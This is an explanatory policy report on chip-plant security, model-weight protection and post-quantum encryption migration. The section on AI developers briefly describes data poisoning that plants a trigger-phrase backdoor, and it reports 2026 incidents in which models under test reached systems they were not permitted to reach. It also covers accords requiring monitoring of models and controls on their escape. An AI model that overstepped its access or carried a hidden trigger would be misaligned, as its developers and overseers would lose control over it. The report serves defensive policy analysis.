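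Court records give better evidence of successful thefts, and many of the thieves were insiders. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to three quarters of Korea’s chip tech leaks* analysed 24 South Korean cases from the past 20 years and found that 18 had links to China. In one, a supplier's employee entered a plant of the memory maker SK hynix with a USB drive hidden in a sock. The employee copied recipes from a cleaning tool's control screen and later emailed stolen material to a Chinese competitor. Blocking unknown USB drives might have prevented the theft, but a firewall would not have.

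Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager in July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). Court cases probably overstate the share of thefts committed by insiders, because prosecutors can try an employee much more easily than a hacker abroad.

### Altered chips

An attacker who could change a design file or a mask (the stencil-like plate that carries a layer's pattern) might add a hidden circuit that leaks secrets or disables the chip on command. No such tampering inside a chip plant has been publicly confirmed. It would take rare skill, and an attacker can usually get the same result more easily through software.

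A hidden circuit would also be hard to detect, because factory tests check that a chip does what it should, and the circuit may do nothing until somebody triggers it. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, reported in 2023 that they had photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which they had changed 40 details. They found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. Today's most advanced chips have much smaller features than that, and the method destroys the chip it examines.

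Changing a recipe would be simpler and could make chips fail early. This might cost more than a shutdown because, as in the photoresist accident, a plant keeps processing damaged wafers until somebody notices.

### Standards for tools and plants

In 2022 SEMI, the industry's trade and standards body, published two standards that address what went wrong at TSMC. One of them, SEMI E187, requires the maker of a new tool to deliver it with an operating system that still receives patches, secure its network connections, protect it against malware, control who can log in and record security events.

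SEMI E188 covers malware that arrives with equipment or during maintenance. It requires tool makers to scan for malware and known vulnerabilities and give the plant a report. Such a scan would probably have caught the 2018 infection before the tool reached TSMC, while E187's requirements make it harder for malware to spread from one new tool to another.

Neither standard does much to protect the thousands of older tools already in a plant. A tool can also outlast support for its operating system. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 7 in January 2020, and a machine that met E187 on delivery may be running an unsupported system ten years later. Plants therefore still need internal firewalls that can contain an infection.

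In February 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft profile that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to chip manufacturing. The profile covers the plant, its tools and the company's office systems, and helps managers decide which security outcomes matter most for goals such as keeping production running. It is voluntary and NIST does not certify companies against it, so a company's claim to follow it proves little.

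TSMC helped develop E187 and requires new tools to meet it. Taiwan's government has promoted it among local tool makers. There appear to be no public figures for how many new or installed tools worldwide meet either standard.

### Why concentration cuts both ways

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Its 2025 revenue was about $122.4 billion, according to TechRadar's *TSMC confirms cyberattack and data breach* (2026), so a complete halt in production would delay around $2.3 billion of its sales a week, and its customers would lose money too.

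Suppose every chip maker has a 2% chance each year of stopping production for a month. If ten equal firms supply a product, there is an 18% chance that at least one stops, but buyers would usually lose only a tenth of that month's supply and might cover it from stock. If one firm supplies everything, there is a 2% chance that buyers lose all of that month's supply. The average loss is the same in both cases, but far fewer buyers could survive losing a whole month's supply.

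Concentration also makes the work easier to organise. Officials securing American water must deal with about 50,000 community systems, whereas a few chip makers buy most of the advanced tools. A single clause in their contracts can change how tool makers write software for every customer, which makes safer tools a best-shot problem, where one strong effort can protect everyone.

Buyers have limited power over some suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, so a chip maker cannot threaten to buy them elsewhere. The supply chain also includes many small firms. *A chipgyártás élvonalában sem jut mindig ember IT-biztonságra* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, cites South Korean government data showing that several of the country's suppliers of strategic technology, including a maker of chip parts, have no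 dedicated security staff.

### What governments can demand

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing. To qualify for a grant, a company needed policies against counterfeit chips and a workable plan to manage supply chain risks, including risks to the confidentiality and integrity of its products and information. The law did not name a technical standard such as E187, and many details of individual awards are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the plans were.

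The law's strictest security conditions concern China. For ten years, a grant recipient may not substantially expand advanced chip production there or in other "countries of concern", and the government can take back the whole grant if it does. Recipients also face limits on joint research with certain foreign firms. These rules keep companies from voluntarily transferring technology abroad, but they do not protect against malware or theft.

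The government has the most influence over a grant recipient while it still has money to pay out. Commerce normally released funds as companies reached agreed milestones, and it could have included a security test among them. In August 2025 it exchanged Intel's remaining grants for shares and dropped the project milestones, although it kept the limits on expansion in certain countries. The government can still press Intel to improve security as a shareholder, but it can no longer withhold grant payments.

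Subsidies also reach only part of a company. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants is about 5% of one year's revenue, and its most important plants are in Taiwan. Customers such as Apple and Nvidia buy from those plants and could ask for security audits, though they have few alternative suppliers. Governments could strengthen such demands by including them in their own contracts for chips and computers.

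Export policy mostly controls who gets chip technology. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the Netherlands requires export licences for many of ASML's machines. A government could make a licence depend on how well the buyer protects the equipment, but this would not help secure domestic plants, which can buy equipment made in their own country without an export licence.

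Taiwan and South Korea rely heavily on criminal law against theft. Since 2022, stealing core technology for a hostile foreign power has carried up to 12 years in prison in Taiwan. South Korea requires firms to protect designated technologies and to clear exports of them with the government, but its courts have been lenient. Korea JoongAng Daily found that 44 of 90 defendants went to prison, for an average of about two years and seven months. One employee with a hidden USB drive received a suspended sentence.

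Japan has paid more attention to production. In 2025 its economy ministry published voluntary guidelines for securing operational technology in chip plants, drawing on the SEMI standards. European Union law requires larger makers of electronics and machinery, including chip plants and tool makers, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents.

A government-funded Dutch study rated the country's chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference and called for stricter vetting at sites like ASML (James, 2026, *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*). The Dutch government has also tried direct control. In September 2025 it used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker, because it feared that the company would move technology and production abroad. But a state cannot command the part of a supply chain that lies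 in another country. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factories there, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended the veto order in November.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate such policies among friendly countries. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

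In the text printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call protecting sensitive technology and the critical infrastructure behind AI supply chains "a shared endeavor". The text defines sensitive technology as goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft would give hostile actors a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. The critical infrastructure includes ports, communications and energy systems. The signatories resolve to set up working groups, with five proposed, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on the security and resilience of AI.

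The declaration sets no deadlines, provides no money, has no means of enforcement and does not mention E187 or any other standard for plants. It reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce each country's own policies but does not commit signatories to stronger safeguards against theft, although Business Today wrote that it does. Three days after the signing, the Emirati state news agency's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (WAM, 2026) still described the groups as proposed and said participants had discussed what they could deliver in six months.

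Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that, on the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department separately issued a rule to stop China-based companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. That rule has legal force, but it governs who may use chips and does not address the security of the plants. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by objecting to "exclusive groupings" in AI.

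The ten signatories do not include Taiwan, home to TSMC, or the Netherlands, home to ASML. But they are home to Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and many of the largest tool makers, and TSMC has plants in the United States and Japan. If the working groups agreed to require E187 and E188 at every plant their governments subsidise, tool makers would face one set of requirements instead of several and have a strong reason to meet it everywhere.

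## Securing AI developers and their models

A thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run it, whereas a stolen chip design is of little use without a plant that can make the chip. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards and use the model without being monitored. At least one leading model had leaked by 2024, and a developer cannot recall a file once it is public.

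### What a developer has to protect

Model weights take up terabytes of storage, so defenders can notice or block a transfer of that size. Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give a method away. It recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people see a whole method.

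The computing clusters that train and run models need protection too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that a single site can hold weights, methods and training data, which makes it attractive to foreign states and dishonest insiders. An enemy may also want to destroy such a site. Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centres, as Johnson reported.

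AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running programs or sending messages. They do this using accounts, passwords and connections to other software, and someone who takes over those connections can misuse an agent without accessing the model's weights.

Outside hackers are the most familiar threat to AI developers and their models, but a vetted employee can copy files that a firewall would keep from a hacker. Saboteurs may want to damage a model rather than steal it, for example by planting text in its training data that makes it misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. A model can also go beyond what its developer has permitted. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached systems they were not supposed to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

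Some defences work against several of these threats. A network with no outside connection makes it harder for a spy to send the weights out or for a model to get out by itself. It does much less against poisoned training data, because the developer deliberately brings training data into the network.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's report, whose lead author was Sella Nevo, set out five numbered security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

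| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a malicious insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable agencies on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

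The levels are based largely on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed strongly, so the boundaries between levels are rough. The levels are still useful because a company that uses them to call its model "secure" has to specify which attackers it is secure against. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up five matching levels for training methods.

Developers rarely place themselves on the scale. In May 2025 Anthropic said its strengthened protections should stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted it specifically from this claim. This level of protection is close to level 3. No leading developer appears to have claimed level 4 or 5 since then.

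### What the top level would take

The fullest specification of level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. No developer appears to have announced a site that meets the draft.

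The draft would put research on a network with no connection to the internet. The model weights would be kept in more isolated "enclaves" on that network, where computers run only approved and digitally signed programs. The outgoing connection from each enclave would be physically unable to carry much data.

If a model's weights take up two terabytes, an intruder could copy them in about 27 minutes over a line carrying 10 gigabits per second. Limiting the line to one megabit per second would increase that to about six months, while still allowing it to carry some 20,000 words of the model's answers every second. The developer would still have to monitor the line, because an intruder who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them in about a month and a half. The limit would not protect training methods, which an intruder could copy in a few seconds.

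Some of the equipment the draft calls for does not exist yet, such as AI chips that keep weights encrypted except inside the chip, even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor for this protection, and chip makers' security claims generally do not cover attackers who can physically open the machine. New hardware features take years to design, so developers have to ask for them now.

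The draft does not resolve whether companies can vet their own staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. If the links cannot, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026, analyses threats to AI data centres and makes what it calls basic recommendations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5, the top of the scale. That effort would be a full mobilisation.

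### What only a state can readily supply

An intelligence agency may detect an attack on an AI developer while it is being planned, before the developer can see it on its own network. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI. This help could include shared information, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

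To receive classified warnings, a company needs staff with security clearances and a secure room to read them in. Those staff may be unable to tell the company's engineers why a system has to change, which slows the work. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign. Agencies could avoid much of this difficulty by declassifying the practical part of a warning, such as which connections to block.

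States also have an advantage in vetting. A company can interview an applicant's referees, but a government can search intelligence files and ask its allies what they know. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring for developers' staff, which they call the closest a private firm could come to government clearance. Clearance takes time, however. If 200 researchers each wait six months for it, the developer loses 100 researcher-years on its most sensitive projects, and some applicants will take jobs elsewhere. Intensive monitoring may drive others away.

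Government specialists can test a model against secret attack techniques, which outside testers cannot do without clearances. But the civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Testing can delay a release by weeks and expose the developer's trade secrets to officials, though the developer needs few extra staff. The lack of published findings mainly hurts other companies and the public, who no longer learn what the testers found.

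Protected sites are probably the most expensive item. A company can build to the standards that intelligence agencies use for their own secure rooms, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. But it generally cannot shoot down drones, because US law reserves that power for certain public bodies. Researchers at such a site could not work from home, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect limits on researchers' travel and communications. Experiments would slow down because every new program and batch of data would have to pass checks before entering the site.

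A developer that accepted all this alone would fall behind rivals that did not, so it has even less reason than a power company to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Public money would help, but requiring every leading developer to do the same would address the competitive disadvantage more directly.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

So far the US government has asked developers mainly for early access to their models. Section 3 of the order that created Gold Eagle gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones.

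The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The White House order bases this threshold on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that because the tests are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold.

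A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to better defend critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, according to the essay *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The order does not say what happens if officials find something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model.

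Section 3 also may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release a model, but this clause does not limit the government's other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

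Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

### The framework since August

Officials finished the framework by 3 August and presented it to invited companies the next day. They decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and allied governments did not know whether they could count as trusted partners. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers.

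Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report of leaked details, says that the framework exempts open-source models and limits how developers' own staff can use a new model during the 30-day review. The government has not confirmed either point. An exemption for open models would leave a large gap, since anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. The limits on staff, if confirmed, would hinder developers, who increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones.

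In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government does not appear to have said since then which models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether any developer changed a model as a result, so nobody outside the framework can check whether it is working well.

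Critics say developers cannot really refuse to take part. The events of June support this view, because OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch just after seeing what happened to Anthropic. There is no comparable public evidence of pressure since August, though secrecy would hide any. Ropes & Gray expects a slower process, in which customers and courts come to treat a voluntary scheme as the standard once enough companies join.

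### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

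Officials from the Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

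None of these dates has arrived yet. It will be easy to check whether companies meet them, such as whether each has an auditor on 1 January, but harder to tell whether the audits are any good. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its auditor and what the auditor tests. Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but those auditors follow shared standards and answer to a regulator.

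The accord has no legal force, but Trump described it as morally binding. It deals mostly with what models can do and how they behave. As reported, it sets no standard for protecting model weights, so a company could keep every promise in it and remain at level 2 or 3 on RAND's scale.

### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, wants the government to add AI to the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would cover everything from chips and data centres to models. The group argues that banks, hospitals and government offices increasingly depend on a handful of models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once.

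Former officials told CyberScoop that a designation raises a sector's priority and gives it access to government services, often for free. These include help after an attack, security software and intelligence on current threats. The proposal also addresses a gap, because the Treasury, Commerce, the NSA and CISA all have a role in AI security and none is clearly in charge.

The strongest argument against designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector is that it would add a label and a dispute over which agency leads, without making model weights much harder to steal. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, saw a similar attempt to designate space systems stall because every department had to agree on the lead agency. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, says that the existing 16 sectors function very unevenly. Thousands of water systems still have no engineer despite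 belonging to a sector, and designation would not provide AI developers with government vetting or tamper-resistant chips.

Designation could also divert CISA's scarce staff from small water utilities to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which can pay for their own security. Parts of the proposed sector, including chip plants and data centres, overlap with existing sectors.

Travis Rosiek of the data security company Rubrik supports designation in a commentary for SC Media, but warns against using it to slow deployment or impose rigid checklists. Such uses are hard to rule out, because a designation does little to determine what rules might follow.

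Adding individual companies to existing sectors would be simpler than creating a seventeenth. Hayden says CISA's director can do this under ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Homeland Security Department introduced in July. That would bring in the few developers and data centres whose failure would do the most damage, without waiting for departments to agree on a new sector. Kolasky considers it an open question whether the programme will improve on what it replaced. If it fails, or if AI outages begin to spread across sectors as Americans for Responsible Innovation expects, the case for a separate sector will be much stronger. Researchers could test whether outages spread this way by asking hospitals and banks how they coped with Anthropic's 19-day shutdown.

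### Does closer state control reduce theft or concentrate power?

Supporters of government control argue that a company cannot expect to hold off a level 5 attacker, a foreign agency willing to spend $1 billion. They say the state has tools against such an agency that it will not give a company without oversight. They add that a stolen model could harm the whole country, not just its developer.

But helping developers with security is different from controlling their releases. Vetting, warnings and guarded sites make weights harder to steal. A pre-release review tells officials what a model can do, which may prevent misuse, but it does nothing to keep spies out of the developer's network. It can even create another target, since the Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may go after sensitive details of models held in federal systems. Intelligence agencies have been robbed before.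 The WannaCry malware that stopped TSMC's tools in 2018 spread using a technique stolen from the NSA.

Suppose a foreign state has a 5% chance each year of stealing a developer's weights, and government help cuts this to 2.5%. If an agency then keeps its own copy, with a separate 3% chance of theft, the total risk rises to about 5.4%, slightly above the original 5%. Officials can avoid the added risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers. The order mentions only "access", so the public cannot tell which method officials use.

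The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it objects to one person deciding in secret who gets a model early and when everyone else may have it. It notes that under unpublished rules, an administration could make its own party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party, or approve one company's model and hold back a rival's. These scenarios are hypothetical, but the administration had already threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

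Security help can also give the government leverage over companies. In April 2025 Trump revoked the security clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at a private security company. An AI developer whose researchers all needed government clearances could be treated the same way. The right to appeal the loss of a clearance to an independent body would therefore matter as much to AI companies as any rule on model releases.

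Others object on grounds of competition. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. The effect depends on how long releases are delayed. Companies can plan around a fixed 30-day review, but an open-ended one makes it hard to schedule a launch or make commitments to customers.

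De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and proposes published thresholds and time limits. Export rules on encryption did this for decades. The government published what strength of encryption needed approval but kept secret how it assessed products. Officials could publish the kinds of hacking task that trigger a review without revealing the test.

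The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would settle part of this by law. It would require developers to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This would be formally stricter than the present framework, but more predictable. Because the NSA's recommendations would generally bind the company, developers would also need the quick access to a court that the Center for American Progress recommends.

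## Replacing encryption across an economy

Encryption makes stolen model weights unreadable without the key. It also protects bank payments, medical records and the remote log-ins engineers use to reach a substation. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Governments therefore want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers.

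An organisation cannot replace its encryption alone, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. If half the machines on a network support it and machines connect at random, only a quarter of connections (0.5 × 0.5) can use it. A bank also has to wait for its software suppliers, which may be waiting for a chip maker. Some devices hold a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware, and no update can change it.

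Every firm has a reason to wait for others to replace their encryption first. A government can help by setting a deadline and refusing to buy products that miss it. The Year 2000 effort also involved many interdependent suppliers, but it had a fixed deadline, whereas nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption.

### Keys, signatures and stored messages

Two computers can scramble their messages quickly if they share a secret key. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on one even if others are listening. Suppose a laptop and a bank openly choose the numbers 5 and 23. The laptop secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The bank secretly picks 15, divides 5^15 by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The laptop then divides 19^6 by 23, and the bank divides 8^15 by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their shared key.

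An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, but needs the 6 or the 15 to calculate the 2. Anyone could try every possibility with numbers this small, but if the numbers had hundreds of digits, the best published methods would take an ordinary computer far too long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a method that would be fast enough on a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have built.

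Digital signatures use a similar pair of keys. A manufacturer signs a software update with a private key, and each device checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could sign a malicious update, and the devices would install it.

Encryption can also fail years after somebody uses it. Suppose a diplomatic message sent in 2026 has to stay secret for 20 years. If a foreign agency records it and gets a suitable quantum computer in 2038, the agency can read the message eight years too early, even if the sender adopted better encryption in 2030. Security specialists call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA (2026) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

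Signatures are less exposed to this problem, because a forged signature works only while a device still trusts the old key. But a controller bought today may still trust that key in 2045.

### The statements of 2 December 2026

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, issued a joint statement with the NSA and CISA. The agencies said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They had studied the discoveries with the technology companies involved and concluded that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

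The agencies still asked industry to upgrade quickly because they expect criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities. The Paypers (2026) notes that the statement did not identify the affected systems or give timelines or technical requirements. The agencies also did not name the companies or explain how the discoveries work. The NSA mentioned the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which suggests they are a separate danger but does not establish that anyone could exploit them with an ordinary computer.

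The NSA's own release that day sounded more alarming. It described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and called for the move to post-quantum methods to accelerate immediately. The two texts are compatible, because an attack could be too expensive for most hackers today and still threaten information that must be kept secret for decades. The NSA was also writing mainly for the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* defines as those used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

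Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then issued a short statement of support. According to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), they urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and said they were helping customers do so. They gave no details of the discoveries. In separate posts quoted by WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" that was "a big deal".

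British and Australian agencies joined the call, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to migrate faster. For most others, he recommended better general security and a "measured approach" to migration.

### Anthropic's papers on lattices

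On 30 November, two days before the statements, Anthropic published four papers about the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Both rely on the great difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. They use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys shorter but might give an attacker something to exploit.

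One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only when keys are far larger than any in use. As an invented example, suppose an old method takes n³ steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 1,000,000 × n². The new method is faster only when n is above a million. At a realistic size of 1,000, it takes 1,000 times as many steps as the old one. Anthropic found the quantum algorithm "dramatically slower" at real key sizes. Anthropic now has slightly less long-term confidence in structured lattices because of this paper, and more in unstructured ones because of the other three.

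Several press accounts conflate these papers with the discoveries behind the government's warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* presents Anthropic's research as an example of the advances the NSA cited, although the NSA's release does not mention it. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* describes the papers under a heading about what prompted the warning. But Anthropic's results are public, whereas the agencies withheld the discoveries behind their warning and attributed them to more than one company. The agencies also told people to adopt the standards that Anthropic had studied, which they would be unlikely to do if those standards were the problem.

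None of this rules out some overlap. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* points out that the government has not said whether its warning concerns more than Anthropic's published work. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a security executive who suspects that a rumour about AI cracking RSA, a widely used older encryption method, prompted the advisory. Officials have not confirmed the rumour or said that anyone has broken current encryption.

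A manager who mistakenly believes that the new standards have failed may stop migrating to them. Daniele Micciancio, one of the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's papers, warned that stopping would leave companies on RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Another reviewer, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, expects researchers to improve the attack but thinks it is still very far from practical.

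### Whom the deadlines bind

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. It put the White House Office of Management and Budget and the National Cyber Director in charge of the federal migration, and gave each agency 30 days to appoint someone to lead its own (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). National security systems follow a separate policy, and the NSA (2026) restated its dates in October.

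| Date | Requirement | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New commercial systems must be able to run quantum-resistant algorithms | Buyers of national security systems, and through them their suppliers |
| By 2030 | Retire older systems that cannot run those algorithms | Owners of national security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Use post-quantum methods to agree on keys | Federal agencies, for high-value assets and high-impact systems |
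| 31 December 2031 | Use post-quantum signatures | The same federal systems |

The last two dates come from Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which is right for keys but a year early for signatures. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets out how agencies should carry out the order, but excludes national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, the defence department's own strategy calls for post-quantum methods on high-impact systems by 2030 and across the wider force by 2031.

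None of the dates in the table directly binds a private power company or hospital. The White House order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* makes it policy to "assist" owners of critical infrastructure with their transitions. Britain's guidance sets a slower timetable, under which large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. Google has set itself a target of 2029.

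The January 2027 rule could still help private operators. A firewall maker that adds the new algorithms to win defence contracts can sell the same product to a water company. But if the maker sells a government version at a higher price, private operators gain little.

### How an organisation makes the change

Staff begin with an inventory of where encryption is used, because it is hidden inside many products. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA wants the inventory to cover web connections, private network links, remote log-ins, wi-fi, identity cards and the signing of software. For each use, staff need to know the algorithm, the supplier, and whether an update can change the algorithm.

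The next step is to decide what to replace first. Links that carry long-lived secrets should come early, since an enemy may already be recording them. Purchases of equipment with a fixed key should also be dealt with early, because every such device bought now adds to the cost of replacement later. A website that publishes bus timetables can wait, because its information is already public.

Web connections are often the quickest to fix. They use a protocol called TLS, and its current version, TLS 1.3, supports hybrid key exchange, in which two computers combine a key from an older method with one from a post-quantum method, so an attacker has to break both. This protects users if someone finds a flaw in the post-quantum method before large quantum computers exist. Once they exist, security depends only on the post-quantum method. The NSA wants operators to upgrade servers to TLS 1.3, turn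 on the post-quantum settings and remove weaker options.

Signatures take longer to replace because the steps have to happen in order. A browser checks that a bank's website is genuine using a certificate signed by an authority it already trusts. The authority has to create new keys and get browsers and devices to accept them before it can issue post-quantum certificates to the bank. Software makers also need new signing keys, and customers' machines have to recognise them.

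The hardest case is a hardware root of trust, a public key or a short piece of code that the manufacturer builds permanently into a chip. When a device starts, the chip uses it to check the signature on the firmware, the basic software that runs the device. This stops an intruder from installing altered firmware. But if someone learns to forge the old type of signature, the chip will accept the forgery, and the owner may have to replace the device. Slides by Stern (2026), who leads the NSA's quantum-resistance work, list LMS and XMSS among the algorithms the agency approves for firmware signatures. Both rely on hash functions, the kind of calculation used for digital fingerprints, so a flaw in lattice-based algorithms would not affect them.

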